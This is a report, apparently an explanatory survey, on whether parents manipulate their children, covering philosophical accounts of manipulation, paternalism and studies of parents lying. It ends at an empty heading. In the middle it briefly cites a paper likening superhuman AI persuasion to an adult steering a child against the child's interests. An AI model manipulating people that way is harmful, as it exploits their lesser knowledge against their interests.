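# Manipulation in how parents shape their children's beliefs and preferences

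## What is manipulation, and why are parents a hard case?

Parents shape what their children believe and want through teaching, example, praise, punishment and household rules. Much of this influence is necessary. Some of it resembles what people call manipulation between adults, and philosophers disagree about how far the word applies inside a family and what would follow if it did. A similar question arises about an AI system with far more knowledge than the people talking to it.

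Suppose a parent wants a five-year-old to leave the playground, and the child wants to stay. The parent could give a reason, explaining that Grandma is coming to dinner and they will miss her if they don't go now. The parent could lie and say that the playground closes in five minutes. The parent could offer an ice cream on the way home, or sigh, look wounded and say how much it hurts when nobody listens. Or the parent could pick the child up and walk to the car.

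Giving the child a reason is persuasion, because the parent offers it openly and leaves the child to weigh it. Carrying the child off is at the other extreme, since the child's decision plays no part in what happens. Some writers call this compulsion and reserve the word coercion for threats that nobody could reasonably resist, but this report counts both as outright coercion. Manipulation is influence that is neither open persuasion by reasons nor outright coercion, and people usually think that it interferes with how the target decides. The lie, the ice cream and the wounded look may all be manipulation. But much of the influence between persuasion and coercion looks innocent, such as dressing well for a job interview, so a theory of manipulation has to explain what distinguishes the manipulative kind.

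### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most theories of manipulation into three rough categories.

According to bypassing accounts, manipulation gets around or impairs the target's reasoning. The purest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message to drink Coke makes someone go and buy one without deliberating. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this. Hardly any everyday tactic bypasses deliberation so completely, so many defenders of the account make the weaker claim that the target doesn't notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The political theorist Alan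 Ware had suggested a similar view in 1981. This view fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon could exploit this without the patient noticing.

Nagging is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. People routinely call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, yet a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the goal nor the method. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is just as obvious. Others drop the secrecy requirement and hold that manipulation brings something non-rational into the decision. This definition is too broad, because it also covers graphic pictures of what smoking does and wearing a good suit to an interview.

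In Massimo Renzo's recent version, which avoids the word "bypass", the manipulator uses the target's own reasoning and interferes with the target's efforts to respond properly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the awkward question of which reasons such views mean. They could be reasons as the target sees them, reasons of self-interest, or moral reasons, and these may differ greatly for a five-year-old on a climbing frame at dusk.

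Trickery accounts of manipulation start from the idea of deception and broaden it. In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) describes manipulators as adjusting another person's psychological levers, the three main ones being belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. People act manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In the main example, Shakespeare's Iago gets Othello to read a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of his wife's infidelity, then works on the jealousy that follows. Claudia Mills holds a similar view, on which the manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones.

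In 1996, Noggle held that what counts as ideal depends on the influencer's own view. He modelled this on lying, since a person who asserts what he disbelieves has lied even if the statement turns out to be true. One attractive consequence is that someone who describes a famine vividly, so that a friend feels the sadness the facts deserve, is not manipulating the friend, although the appeal is to feeling. A consequence that is harder to accept is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone either. Noggle accepts this, but adds that the sincere racist may do something worse. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which it matters whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. The choice of standard matters a great deal for parents, because most of them believe what they teach.

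Trickery accounts have trouble with cases in which nobody seems to be fooled. Suppose a boy's friends truthfully tell him they will stop seeing him unless he smokes. He believes nothing false, and his worry fits the facts. Noggle's theory does cover some cases of this kind. In one of his examples, Hansel sulks to get his choice of restaurant when it is Gretel's turn to choose. Noggle counts this as manipulation because Hansel is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should. But honest peer pressure doesn't have to give anything too much weight.

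The smoking case is central for those who think of manipulation as pressure. On their account, the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person, but not by enough to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the best-known example in their 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best and could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms. Joel Feinberg similarly placed manipulation on a scale of force that runs from compulsion and coercion down to enticement and simple requests.

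This account does not fit Iago well. He misleads Othello by planting a handkerchief, which attaches no penalty to any choice. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this point and claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

One obvious fix is to join the accounts with an "or", roughly as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. This covers most of the examples but doesn't explain why they should all be called manipulation. In 2025 Noggle proposed that they all involve a mistake: the tricked person acquires a faulty belief or feeling, and the pressured person gives in against their better judgement. This may not be true of everyone who gives in. The patient with the touchy doctor could have sensibly decided that taking a pill was worth it to keep good relations. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, argued that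 manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees.

Anne Barnhill takes a more practical approach, arguing that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In the playground example, this means asking whether the false statement is objectionable, or the consequences the child faces for saying no.

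### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Barnhill's advice separates two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question (is this influence manipulation?) and the evaluation question (if it is, is it wrong, and why?). Someone could think the playground lie is manipulation but harmless, or that carrying off a screaming child isn't manipulation but is much worse than the lie.

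Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator could get a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is by playing on his feelings, most people would want the interrogator to do it. A common position is that circumstances can either outweigh or cancel a presumption against manipulation. If the presumption is only outweighed, there is still a reason to prefer a less manipulative method where one exists, but there is nothing to regret if it is cancelled, as it plausibly is for a feint in football.

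Explanations of why manipulation is wrong also vary, and several of them do not fit children well. Harm cannot fully explain the wrong, because people object to manipulation even when it benefits them. The most popular explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Sarah Buss objects that a manipulated person still makes a choice. Young children raise a more basic problem, because they do not yet have much autonomy to undermine. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now, so a duty to respect an adult's choices does not automatically protect that person as a child.

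Another view is that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator treats a person as a device to operate, using whatever works rather than offering good reasons. This objection does not obviously depend on the target's age. Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between two people. Noggle similarly suggested that friends and loved ones have implicitly agreed not to manipulate each other. A five-year-old has made no such agreement, so if Greenspan is right, we still need to work out the terms between parent and child.

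### Paternalism

Parents who defend a lie or a wounded look often do so on paternalistic grounds, saying it was for the child's own good. Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. Lying can meet the first condition, just as force can.

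Manipulation concerns the means of influence, while paternalism concerns the aim and the lack of consent, so either can occur without the other. A parent who carries a child away from the playground because of lightning is acting paternalistically but not manipulatively. A parent who lies about the playground's closing time to get home for a television programme may be manipulating the child, but is not acting paternalistically.

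Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects only the means people choose to their own ends, and would stop a man who thinks he will float down from jumping out of a window. A strong paternalist is willing to correct the ends themselves. Strong paternalism is much more controversial when directed at adults. Parents practise it daily, and go further by trying to give children ends they do not yet have. John Stuart Mill, a fierce critic of paternalism, thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind must justify doing so, but that with a child, the burden of proof falls on whoever objects to the interference. This presumption favours the parent's authority to decide that it is time to go, but it does not obviously favour lying to the child over giving a reason or picking the child up.

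### What makes parents a hard case

Parents are a hard case first because they know much more than their children. The parent knows when dinner is, what happens to overtired children, and how much the child's wishes will change over the years. The child can check almost none of this. Noggle argues in *Special Agents* that young children lack more than facts. An imprudent adult neglects a future self he or she could identify with, but a young child's future self is a stranger to the child, who has not yet experienced ceasing to want something that once seemed to matter more than anything. However, parents do not know who the child will become either. Noggle compares them to people choosing for someone whose values and projects are hidden from them, and advises people in that position to keep options open and provide things that are useful in almost any life.

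Children also depend on their parents and cannot leave. A patient can ignore a doctor's advice or find another doctor, but a child has a duty to obey, within limits, and no general right to opt out of having parents. Noggle observes that the same arrangement between adults would count as oppression. Dependence also gives mild tactics more force. A friend's sulk spoils an adult's evening, but a parent's displeasure comes from the person who provides the child's food, home and affection. The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a "liberal dilemma of childrearing" that arises from this dependence. The child's vulnerability makes it especially threatening for a parent to impose values, while the child's need for guidance makes it seem especially necessary.

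Parents also cannot avoid the difficulty by standing back, because no neutral option exists. According to Millum, parents and others influence a child's capacities, skills, options and preferences as the child grows. Neglect affects all four as surely as attention does. Noggle argues that a person must already have some values in order to choose values non-arbitrarily, so the first set has to come from somewhere else.

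Parents cannot achieve neutrality by keeping every option open, as one reading of Feinberg's claim that children have a "right to an open future" would require. Millum rejects a right to a maximally open future as implausible. One objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* attributes to Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, is that some good lives are possible only if others are ruled out. For example, years of intensive musical training can make one career possible and rule out several more. A milder rule, that a child should have a reasonable range of options, is easier to accept, but parents then have to use their own values to decide which options matter.

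Parents cannot avoid influencing their children, but that does not excuse every method of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good example of a packed subway train, where everyone will bump into someone. A passenger who takes advantage of the crowding to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors cannot defend this by saying that the rival would have been bumped anyway. Similarly, a parent can still choose whether to influence a child by giving reasons or by lying.

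The most unusual feature of parents' influence is that it helps form the standards by which the child will later judge them. A patient looking back on an operation, by contrast, has at least some standards that the surgeon did not shape. John Rawls proposed that guardians should choose for a child what the child would rationally choose at the age of reason. On one natural reading, the judge is the adult that this particular child will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reading is flawed because the parents partly determine who that adult will be. A girl raised to put music above everything may grow up grateful for the hours of practice, but if she were raised to put friends and the outdoors first, she might be just as grateful that nobody made her practise. She would approve of her childhood either way, so Rawls's test, read this way, does not settle which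 childhood the parents should choose.

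## When does a parent's influence count as manipulation?

On a cold morning, a parent asks a five-year-old, "The red coat or the blue coat?" The parent knows she would rather wear no coat, and wants her to think about colours and forget that she could refuse. She picks red. Most people would call this competent parenting. If a car salesman asked a hesitant customer whether to do the paperwork today or tomorrow, the same people might well call it manipulation. One possible explanation is that a person can only manipulate someone who is roughly an equal.

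### The argument from equality

One argument holds that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, which is possible only if the person was in a position to decide properly, on roughly equal terms with the influencer. On this view, a small child is never on equal terms with a parent, so a parent may frighten or bully a small child but cannot manipulate one.

Some philosophers have come close to this. Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, discusses a 2003 article by Marcia Baron, who wrote that the target's being a child sometimes makes "what would otherwise be manipulation not be manipulation". Baron did not give parents a free hand. Terrifying children into good behaviour was almost always out of bounds, and lying to them was more dubious than exploiting their sympathy. (Baron has since moved to a morally neutral concept of manipulation.)

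Whether the argument works depends on what "equal" means. It could require that the child can respond to reasons at all, knows about as much as the parent, or has a fair chance of noticing the influence.

The easiest condition to defend is that the child must have some capacity to respond to reasons. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) reports that the dominant view is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. A newborn has hardly any such capacities to bypass, so a parent who jiggles keys to stop a newborn crying is not manipulating the child. Renzo's account has the same consequence, because on his view manipulators exploit the target's ability to act on reasons.

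But children develop this capacity early. In 2005 Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff asked children aged three to five to imagine themselves in a future situation and choose the item they would need. Among the three-year-olds, 74% chose correctly, as did 91% of the four-year-olds and 97% of the five-year-olds. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds explained their choice by how things would be later. A child who can do that can respond to a reason for taking a coat, and a fourteen-year-old certainly can. On this reading, the equality argument exempts only the parents of babies and perhaps of toddlers.

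It is hard to say exactly when the exemption ends. Inon retells a story from a parents' website about a couple who lived a mile from the grandparents and drove home by a long route, sometimes for 40 minutes, so that their baby would fall asleep. They were still doing this when the boy, at two and a half, asked why it was so quick to get to Nana's house but took so long to get home. The parents had not changed what they did, but at some point their son had become able to ask for the reason.

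Ignorance makes people easier to manipulate, so a parent's greater knowledge is a poor reason to exempt them from the charge of manipulation. If equality meant equal knowledge, parents would be exempt for much longer, since even a fourteen-year-old knows less than they do about most things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same link between ignorance and manipulation from the trickery account, on which less sophisticated people are especially vulnerable. A crooked car dealer, for example, depends on the buyer knowing less about the car. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests, and lists greater knowledge among the adult's advantages.

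Inon borrows a thought experiment from Anca Gheaus that separates knowledge from the other things children lack. Adult refugees arrive from a remote culture with all the self-control and intelligence of other adults. But nobody understands their language, they have never seen a machine, and traffic frightens them. Suppose a host makes up a law to stop one of them from wandering onto a motorway. The refugee's ignorance may well justify the lie, but it would be odd to say that this ignorance stops the lie from being manipulation.

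Requiring that the target have a fair chance of noticing does not solve the problem either. The five-year-old has almost no chance of spotting what the coat question is for, while a fourteen-year-old would spot it at once. Under this requirement, the parent could manipulate the teenager but not the small child, who is easier to fool. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold nearly the opposite view, that manipulation has to be hidden. Greenspan also thinks noticing makes an influence more acceptable, and argues that dropping hints and steering a conversation are usually unobjectionable when the other person can readily identify and resist them.

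The equality argument therefore works only for babies. With older children, the gaps in knowledge and awareness may help justify a parent's influence, but they do not affect whether it counts as manipulation.

### The coat question at three ages

Suppose the parent asks the same girl the coat question at eight months, five years and fourteen years. At eight months, the parent holds up both coats and puts her in the one she grabs. At fourteen, she has been choosing her own clothes for years.

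| Account | Eight months | Five years | Fourteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, she has no decision to take over | Yes, she could not easily spot it | No, if she sees through it |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes, she wears the coat because it is red | Yes, if it works |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Only if the parent thinks she should be considering "no coat" | Yes, even if it fails |
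| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Probably not on a cold day | Probably not on a cold day |
| Pressure | No | No, refusing costs her nothing extra | Barely, saying "neither" is a little awkward |

The accounts agree about the baby and differ most about the five-year-old. Someone who thinks manipulation must bypass deliberation altogether would say the parent doesn't manipulate the child at any age, since even the five-year-old deliberates, though only about which colour to wear. On Renzo's account, the parent does manipulate her, because manipulation can involve getting people to do what they have no good reason to do or getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The girl has a good reason to wear a coat, since it is cold, but she wears it because she likes red.

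For Noggle, whether the parent manipulates the girl depends on what the parent thinks she should pay attention to. Suppose the parent has already decided that she will wear a coat, by force if necessary. Going without one is then not a real option, and steering her attention away from it hides nothing that the parent thinks she needs to consider. But if the parent would have given in had she objected, she could have refused, and the parent may be keeping a relevant fact from her. So the stricter parent is less manipulative, because the decision to use force had already ruled out refusing when the parent asked the friendly question.

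Some philosophers would deny that this is psychological manipulation, since the parent has only arranged the situation. But the distinction between manipulating someone's psychology and arranging her situation is hard to apply here. The parent has changed which possibilities the girl has in mind, without removing any coat or the possibility of going without one. Greenspan describes a similar case, in which a psychology class trained its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner by looking attentive only when he moved away from it. The class limited his options by changing what came with them, since he could still lecture from the corner, but not to approving faces.

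Greenspan tries to explain what is wrong with manipulation, when something is wrong with it, rather than to define it. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice, which Greenspan compares to price-fixing. Some roles permit some manipulation, as when a teacher hides the dull parts of a subject from beginners. Greenspan's account fits the coat question better than the equality argument does. A parent's fair share of power over a child's clothes is large when the child is five and very small by fourteen. A teenager may also feel insulted, since delicate handling suggests that she couldn't cope with being told it is cold.

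### Where to draw the line

People hide their intentions in many harmless ways, so a hidden intention is not enough to make influence manipulative. It is the most natural candidate for what makes the coat question manipulative, because the trick would fail if the parent said, "I'm asking about colours so that you won't argue". In *Manipulation and Influence*, a defence of the trickery account, Dunstan (2023) imagines a sign in an office toilet reminding staff to wash their hands. A colleague put it up because of one man's habits, but the man thinks it is part of a general campaign. The sign works on him exactly as an ordinary sign would, and Dunstan concludes that he has not been manipulated. Similarly, a parent who secretly hopes their child will become a doctor can leave a good book about the human body on the child's bed without spoiling the child's thinking.

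Requiring any intent may also be too strict. After enough cold mornings, the parent may ask about the coats from habit. In Baron's later work, manipulators need only aim to get their way, even unknowingly, and be reckless about how they do it. Michael Klenk similarly counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target. These looser conditions fit family life, where few parents plan their tactics, but under them much of what tired parents do is manipulative.

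A more precise test is whether the parent tries to produce a state of mind that is faulty by the standard of what a child of that age can manage. Children need simplifications. Inon gives the example of a teacher who tells twelve-year-olds that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees while writing a doctorate on geometries in which they don't. That belief would be a fault in a fellow researcher, but it is a reasonable stage for a twelve-year-old. Similarly, comparing two coats may be about as much comparing as a five-year-old can do.

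But someone has to set the standard for each age. Dunstan argues against using objective standards, because medieval teachers who sincerely taught the theory of the four humours would then have manipulated their apprentices. The target's own standards do not work either, since a liar would not count as manipulating a victim who already believed the lie. That leaves Noggle's standard, the influencer's own view. Dunstan sees an advantage here, because people apply different standards to different people, and a parent can think that strong fear of a road suits a toddler but not a teenager. With children this is also a serious weakness, because the less a parent thinks a child can understand, the fewer of the parent's tricks will count as manipulation. A father who wrongly believes that his fourteen-year-old daughter cannot weigh risks could mislead her constantly without this counting as manipulation.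 It would be better to judge parents by what a child of that age can actually manage, at least where they could easily have found out.

Barnhill's definition adds a clause about self-interest. On her view, manipulators make people fall short of ideals like Noggle's in ways that typically go against the target's interests, or are likely to do so in the circumstances. In her example, a president needs to campaign harder. His adviser knows that he went to Yale and feels an intense malice towards Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. His rivalry is childish, but winning is in his interest, and Barnhill does not count the reminder as manipulation. The coat question looks similar, because being distracted keeps the girl warm. (The clause does leave some room for the opposite verdict, since overlooking an option is the kind of lapse that typically costs people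 something.)

Dunstan replies with a version of the case in which the opponent never went to Princeton and the adviser makes it up. The president benefits just as much, but the adviser has now plainly manipulated him. Dunstan also imagines getting a conspiracy theorist to stop smoking by saying that the government designed nicotine to make people easier to control. The lie improves the smoker's health, but it is clearly manipulative. These cases seem decisive against using benefit to settle whether an act is manipulation. The clause would be a particular problem when applied to parents, who nearly always believe that they are acting for the child's good and are often right, because it would settle by definition whether good aims justify manipulative means.

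The most important question over a whole childhood may be whether an influence strengthens or weakens the child's reasoning. Allen Wood says manipulation may be acceptable, or even admirable, when it trains a child in good habits or in emotional responses that help the child become a healthy, rational adult. Lewin (2024), in *Religious influence and its protection*, asks educators to influence learners while protecting them from that influence. For a parent, this might mean steering a five-year-old into wearing a coat while teaching her to notice when she is cold, so that the steering soon stops working.

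This test can conflict with a concern about deception. In Rousseau's *Emile*, which Inon discusses, the boy Emile asks what use astronomy is. The next day his tutor takes him for a walk and pretends to be lost. Emile is hungry and in tears, and does not know that the town is just behind some bushes. The tutor reminds him that the forest lies north of the town and that shadows point north at noon, and Emile works out that they should walk in the opposite direction to the shadows. The tutor has lied to him, frightened him and staged the whole scene, but has also taught him to reason his way out of a wood. The trickery account rightly classifies this as manipulation. The gain in reasoning counts in the manipulation's favour when we ask whether it was wrong, though the tutor could have set the same puzzle without pretending to be lost.

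### Does being a child make the difference?

Inon accepts that teachers and parents manipulate children all the time and argues that much of it needs no excuse. He began thinking about the subject when, as a new teacher, he noticed himself telling students he was sure they would succeed when he wasn't. He calls manipulation benign when the manipulator has good reasons to believe that it will benefit the target. Merely believing so is not enough, so he does not count it as benign when well-meaning Jehovah's Witness parents tell a child a false story about blood transfusions to keep the child from having one.

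Inon does not treat "manipulation" as a term of criticism, so he separates good cases from bad ones by their consequences, their effect on both people's understanding of the situation, and whether they breach the trust between them. When a parent distracts a girl from objecting to her coat, the consequences seem good. The effect on understanding is more doubtful, partly because the girl never gets to explain to her parent that yesterday's coat made her too hot. Inon thinks this loss of feedback may make manipulation more troubling with children than with adults, because adults already give less weight to what children say. Whether a trick breaches trust depends largely on what the child expects from the parent, and a parent who has always promised to be straight with a child risks more trust by using one.

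Inon's most contentious claim is that manipulating a child is not different in principle from manipulating an adult. He imagines a woman called Jane who hides a bag of sweets from both her child and her partner, each of whom eats too many. The usual explanation for treating the two cases differently is that the partner is autonomous and the child isn't. Inon replies that this relies on a standard of autonomy that doesn't separate adults from children. If autonomy requires acting on principles that express one's whole outlook, an adult who grabs some chips for lunch isn't acting autonomously. If it requires only caring steadily about something and having some self-control, as Amy Mullin argues, young children are often autonomous. He thinks the real differences are how much people know about the situation and whether they live in a close caring relationship with someone who knows them well.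 Both vary by degree and can apply to adults.

Inon is right that no single birthday makes the difference, but differences of degree can still be large. A parent encounters gaps in a five-year-old's knowledge dozens of times a day, while Jane would have to look hard to find any in her partner's. Inon also gives no rule for weighing good consequences against a breach of trust. He says his criteria are meant to guide judgement, so a parent deciding whether to hide the sweets will get a list of things to consider rather than an answer.

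The same doubts apply to the standard justification of paternalism towards children, which is that children lack capacities adults have. Critics compare two hospital patients with identical foot infections, one aged 12 and the other 42. Antibiotics alone give each a 50% chance of survival, and amputation would raise it to 99%. Both patients understand the risk, know that people live well with a prosthetic foot, and refuse the operation. The doctor thinks both are choosing badly but feels bound to respect only the adult's choice. The adult may have better capacities in general but has not made a better decision here, so it is hard to see why those capacities should count.

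One reply is that age is a convenient stand-in for capacity. That may justify a law, but parents and doctors often know the person they are dealing with. Another reply, from the Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro, is that children do not yet make choices of their own in the full sense, because they lack a settled point of view from which to choose. But adults may not meet this standard either. Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and their colleagues followed a group of people for 20 years and found that fewer than 10% ever reasoned from principles that went beyond social convention. None reached the stage of universal ethical principles, the most Kantian on Kohlberg's scale.

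This challenge is strong for a well-informed twelve-year-old but weak for most five-year-olds, who could not follow the conversation about prosthetic feet. It also concerns coercion more than manipulation. The critics suggest that if capacities don't explain what is wrong with overriding an adult, the main harm may be the humiliation and anguish of having one's will overridden, which children feel too. But a child who is successfully manipulated into happily picking the red coat feels neither, so any complaint the child has must have another explanation.

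*Wrongful Influence in Educational Contexts* (Tillson, 2022) offers a better basis for such a complaint. Tillson holds that children's claims about how others influence them rest on their interests in wellbeing, prospective autonomy, and equal concern and respect. Prospective autonomy is the autonomy a child will have later. A parent can damage its development now, which answers the worry that manipulation cannot undermine autonomy a young child does not yet have. The demand for respect applies straight away. Tillson's main example is indoctrination, which he thinks harms children by threatening their ability to reason well. He thinks it also disrespects them by taking away chances to form judgements in response to evidence, even if no lasting harm follows. The coat question takes away one small chance of this kind, and a parent who handled every disagreement the same way would take away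 most of them.

### Upbringing as programming

The examples so far have been single acts. A whole upbringing also resembles the manipulation discussed in debates about free will, where the word usually means reprogramming all or most of a person's mind, for instance by neurosurgery or brainwashing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation. Some philosophers use it to argue that nobody has free will if earlier causes determine everything we do, since we would then be like the victims of such reprogramming. Parents do not operate on brains, but they do supply most of a child's first beliefs and values, and they start before the child can assess any of them. Unlike an adult who is reprogrammed, a child at that stage has no values with which to resist.

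Parents work slowly and with uneven success, they compete with siblings, friends and school for influence, and their children argue back. But slowness alone cannot make an upbringing acceptable, since people can also be brainwashed slowly.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) makes the best-known attempt to explain what goes wrong in drastic cases of manipulation. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come, over the years, to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values just like Ann's. The two now want the same things and reason the same way, yet Ann seems to govern her own life in a way that Beth does not. Mele concludes that a person's history matters as well as her present state of mind, because the brainwashing bypassed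 Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she cannot now shed.

This explains Beth's case well, because she had such capacities and already held values that the brainwashers overrode, but a baby has neither. If values are inauthentic only when they bypass a working capacity for self-control, nothing that parents instil in the first months could be inauthentic, however terrible. But if every value a person acquires without assessing it is inauthentic, then everybody's first values are, including Ann's.

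In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers try to escape this dilemma by arguing that a child's first values are authentic or inauthentic only in relation to the morally responsible person the child should grow into. Education has to supply what responsibility requires, such as some grasp of right and wrong and the ability to deliberate. It must not instil values, or use methods of instilling them, that would later prevent the person from being responsible for acting on those values. On this test, a parent may teach a child to be kind before she can ask why, but may not give her a horror of disobedience so deep that no later reflection could overcome it.

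The standard explains how early influence can be both unavoidable and open to criticism, but it does not distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. The coat question easily meets it, and so might years of small deceptions, provided that the girl grows up able to think for herself. A parent could also fail the standard without manipulating the child, by instilling the horror of disobedience openly, through threats the child understands.

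## Is lying to a child manipulation, and does it do harm?

Years of small lies may pass Haji and Cuypers's test and still be manipulative or cause other harm. Psychologists have studied such lies since 2009 under the name "parenting by lying". In *Parenting by Lying*, Setoh, Low and Heyman (2024) define it as making a statement to deceive a child in order to influence that child. A parent who falsely denies having used drugs is parenting by lying if they do it to back up a warning, but not if they only want to keep their past private.

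A parent's motives are hard to establish, even for the parent. Setoh and colleagues imagine a parent who says that the sky is blue because blue is the birds' favourite colour. This could be a joke or a way to avoid admitting ignorance.

### Four kinds of lie

For *The Honest Truth About Lying Parents* (2025), Kok, Schroer and colleagues interviewed 40 Dutch caregivers of children aged 5 to 12 and sorted their lies into 11 subtypes. Some subtypes, such as lies that protect the parent's privacy or make the parent look better, have little to do with steering the child. Some caregivers lied because of the state they were in, such as feeling overwhelmed, and others because of a conviction, such as the belief that they must protect their child.

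Four broad groups of lies are enough for comparing the accounts of manipulation: false threats, lies that protect feelings, lies that serve the parent, and shared fictions such as Santa Claus.

"If you don't come now, I'll leave you here" is a false threat, and it counts as manipulation on nearly every account. It is trickery because the parent tries to make the child believe and fear something the parent knows will not happen. It is also pressure because the parent attaches a penalty to refusing. For a four-year-old, the prospect of being left behind may be so terrible that the threat is better described as coercion. The child can see what the parent wants, but the threat works only because she doesn't realize it is empty.

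Praising a child's terrible piano playing puts no pressure on her, since she has nothing to refuse. It is still trickery, because the parent tries to make her believe something the parent thinks is false. If the parent does it to keep her practising, it is also hidden influence on a decision. Barnhill would probably not call it manipulation unless overrating her own playing is likely to be bad for her.

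Accounts of manipulation disagree in a different way about lies that serve the parent. One mother in Heyman's research told her child that a shop had no sweets because she wanted to save money and thought the lie would do no harm. Her lie was both trickery and hidden. A parent who lies to keep an old love affair private also creates a false belief, but may not want it to affect what the child does or decides. That lie is deceptive, but it is manipulation only under a very broad definition.

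A shared fiction tricks a child only if the child doesn't know it is made up. If a girl knows that the tea in her toy cup is pretend, a parent who pretends to drink it is not tricking her.

A lie told for the child's good is still trickery, because the parent is trying to produce a false belief. Noggle's standard, which judges influence by the influencer's own view, does not excuse it either, since liars do not believe what they are saying. The rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is a simplification suited to a child's age. Falsely saying "the playground closes in five minutes" is not, because a five-year-old can understand the true closing time.

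### When might a lie be justified?

Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, gives three reasons why lying can be wrong: it can have bad consequences, breach trust and interfere with autonomy. The autonomy reason is weaker for young children, who cannot yet make many decisions of their own. The trust reason is stronger, because few relationships are as close as the one between parent and child. Millum thinks a breach of trust is worse when the relationship is closer, when the breach reveals more ill will, when discovering it would force a bigger rethink of the relationship, and when the lie concerns something that matters more to the person deceived.

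Children also trust their parents to keep them safe, and this is sometimes a reason to lie. Millum's example is a five-year-old who is not ready to hear about a grisly crime on their street. The parent's own convenience is a much weaker excuse, since people do not generally think they may wrong someone for their own benefit.

Millum concludes that most everyday lies to children are unjustified but makes an exception for one very like the playground lie. Telling a young child that the park is closing may be the nicest way to get home in time for dinner if the alternatives are getting angry or carrying the child off. This is plausible, but only after honest methods have failed, such as telling the child that Grandma is coming to dinner. Millum's four factors also explain why "I'll leave you here" is worse than "the park is closing", even though both get the child home. The threat concerns whether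 the parent will look after the child, which is about the most important thing the child trusts the parent to do.

Children seem to draw similar distinctions. *Children's perspectives on parental lying and its effect on trust*, a pilot study of 62 Dutch children aged 8 to 12, found that they judged lies more harshly, and expected them to damage trust more, when the lies benefited the parent rather than the child.

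Millum is strictest about lies on serious subjects such as adoption and terminal illness. An Australian study that included 823 adoptees found greater wellbeing among those who had learned of their adoption earlier and whose families discussed it more openly. In Sweden, Ulrika Kreicbergs and colleagues surveyed all the parents whose children had died of cancer over a six-year period. About a quarter of those who had not talked to their child about death regretted not doing so, while none of those who had talked about it regretted it. Families that talk openly probably differ in other ways too, so these studies can't prove that honesty caused the better outcomes, but they also don't support the usual excuse that the truth would have been worse.

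### How common is it?

Most parents admit to lying to their children. Millum reports that in 2009 Gail Heyman's team gave 127 American undergraduates and 127 American parents scenarios in which a mother lies to her six-year-old. Of the undergraduates, 88% recalled their parents saying something similar, and 78% of the parents said they had done so themselves. About four-fifths of the undergraduates also said their parents had taught them that lying is never acceptable. One parent taught this by telling their children that good people and fairies never lie.

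Heyman, Hsu and colleagues, in *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the U.S. and China*, looked only at lies told to make children behave. They found that 84% of 114 American parents and 98% of 85 parents in China had told at least one. The most common in both countries was a false threat to leave the child alone in public, which about two-thirds of the parents had used, according to KSL's *Majority of parents lie for kids' compliance, study shows*. The Psychologist pointed out that the difference between the countries may not be purely cultural, since the American parents were also more educated.

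These figures count parents who have ever told such a lie, however rarely. In a 2017 survey by Cargill and Curtis, 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said they did so often.

In *Lying Discrepancies in Parenting*, 96.6% of 348 parents reported at least one mismatch between their beliefs about lying, their own lying and what they taught their children. Between a quarter and a half of them felt bad about it, depending on the example.

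### What the studies of harm found

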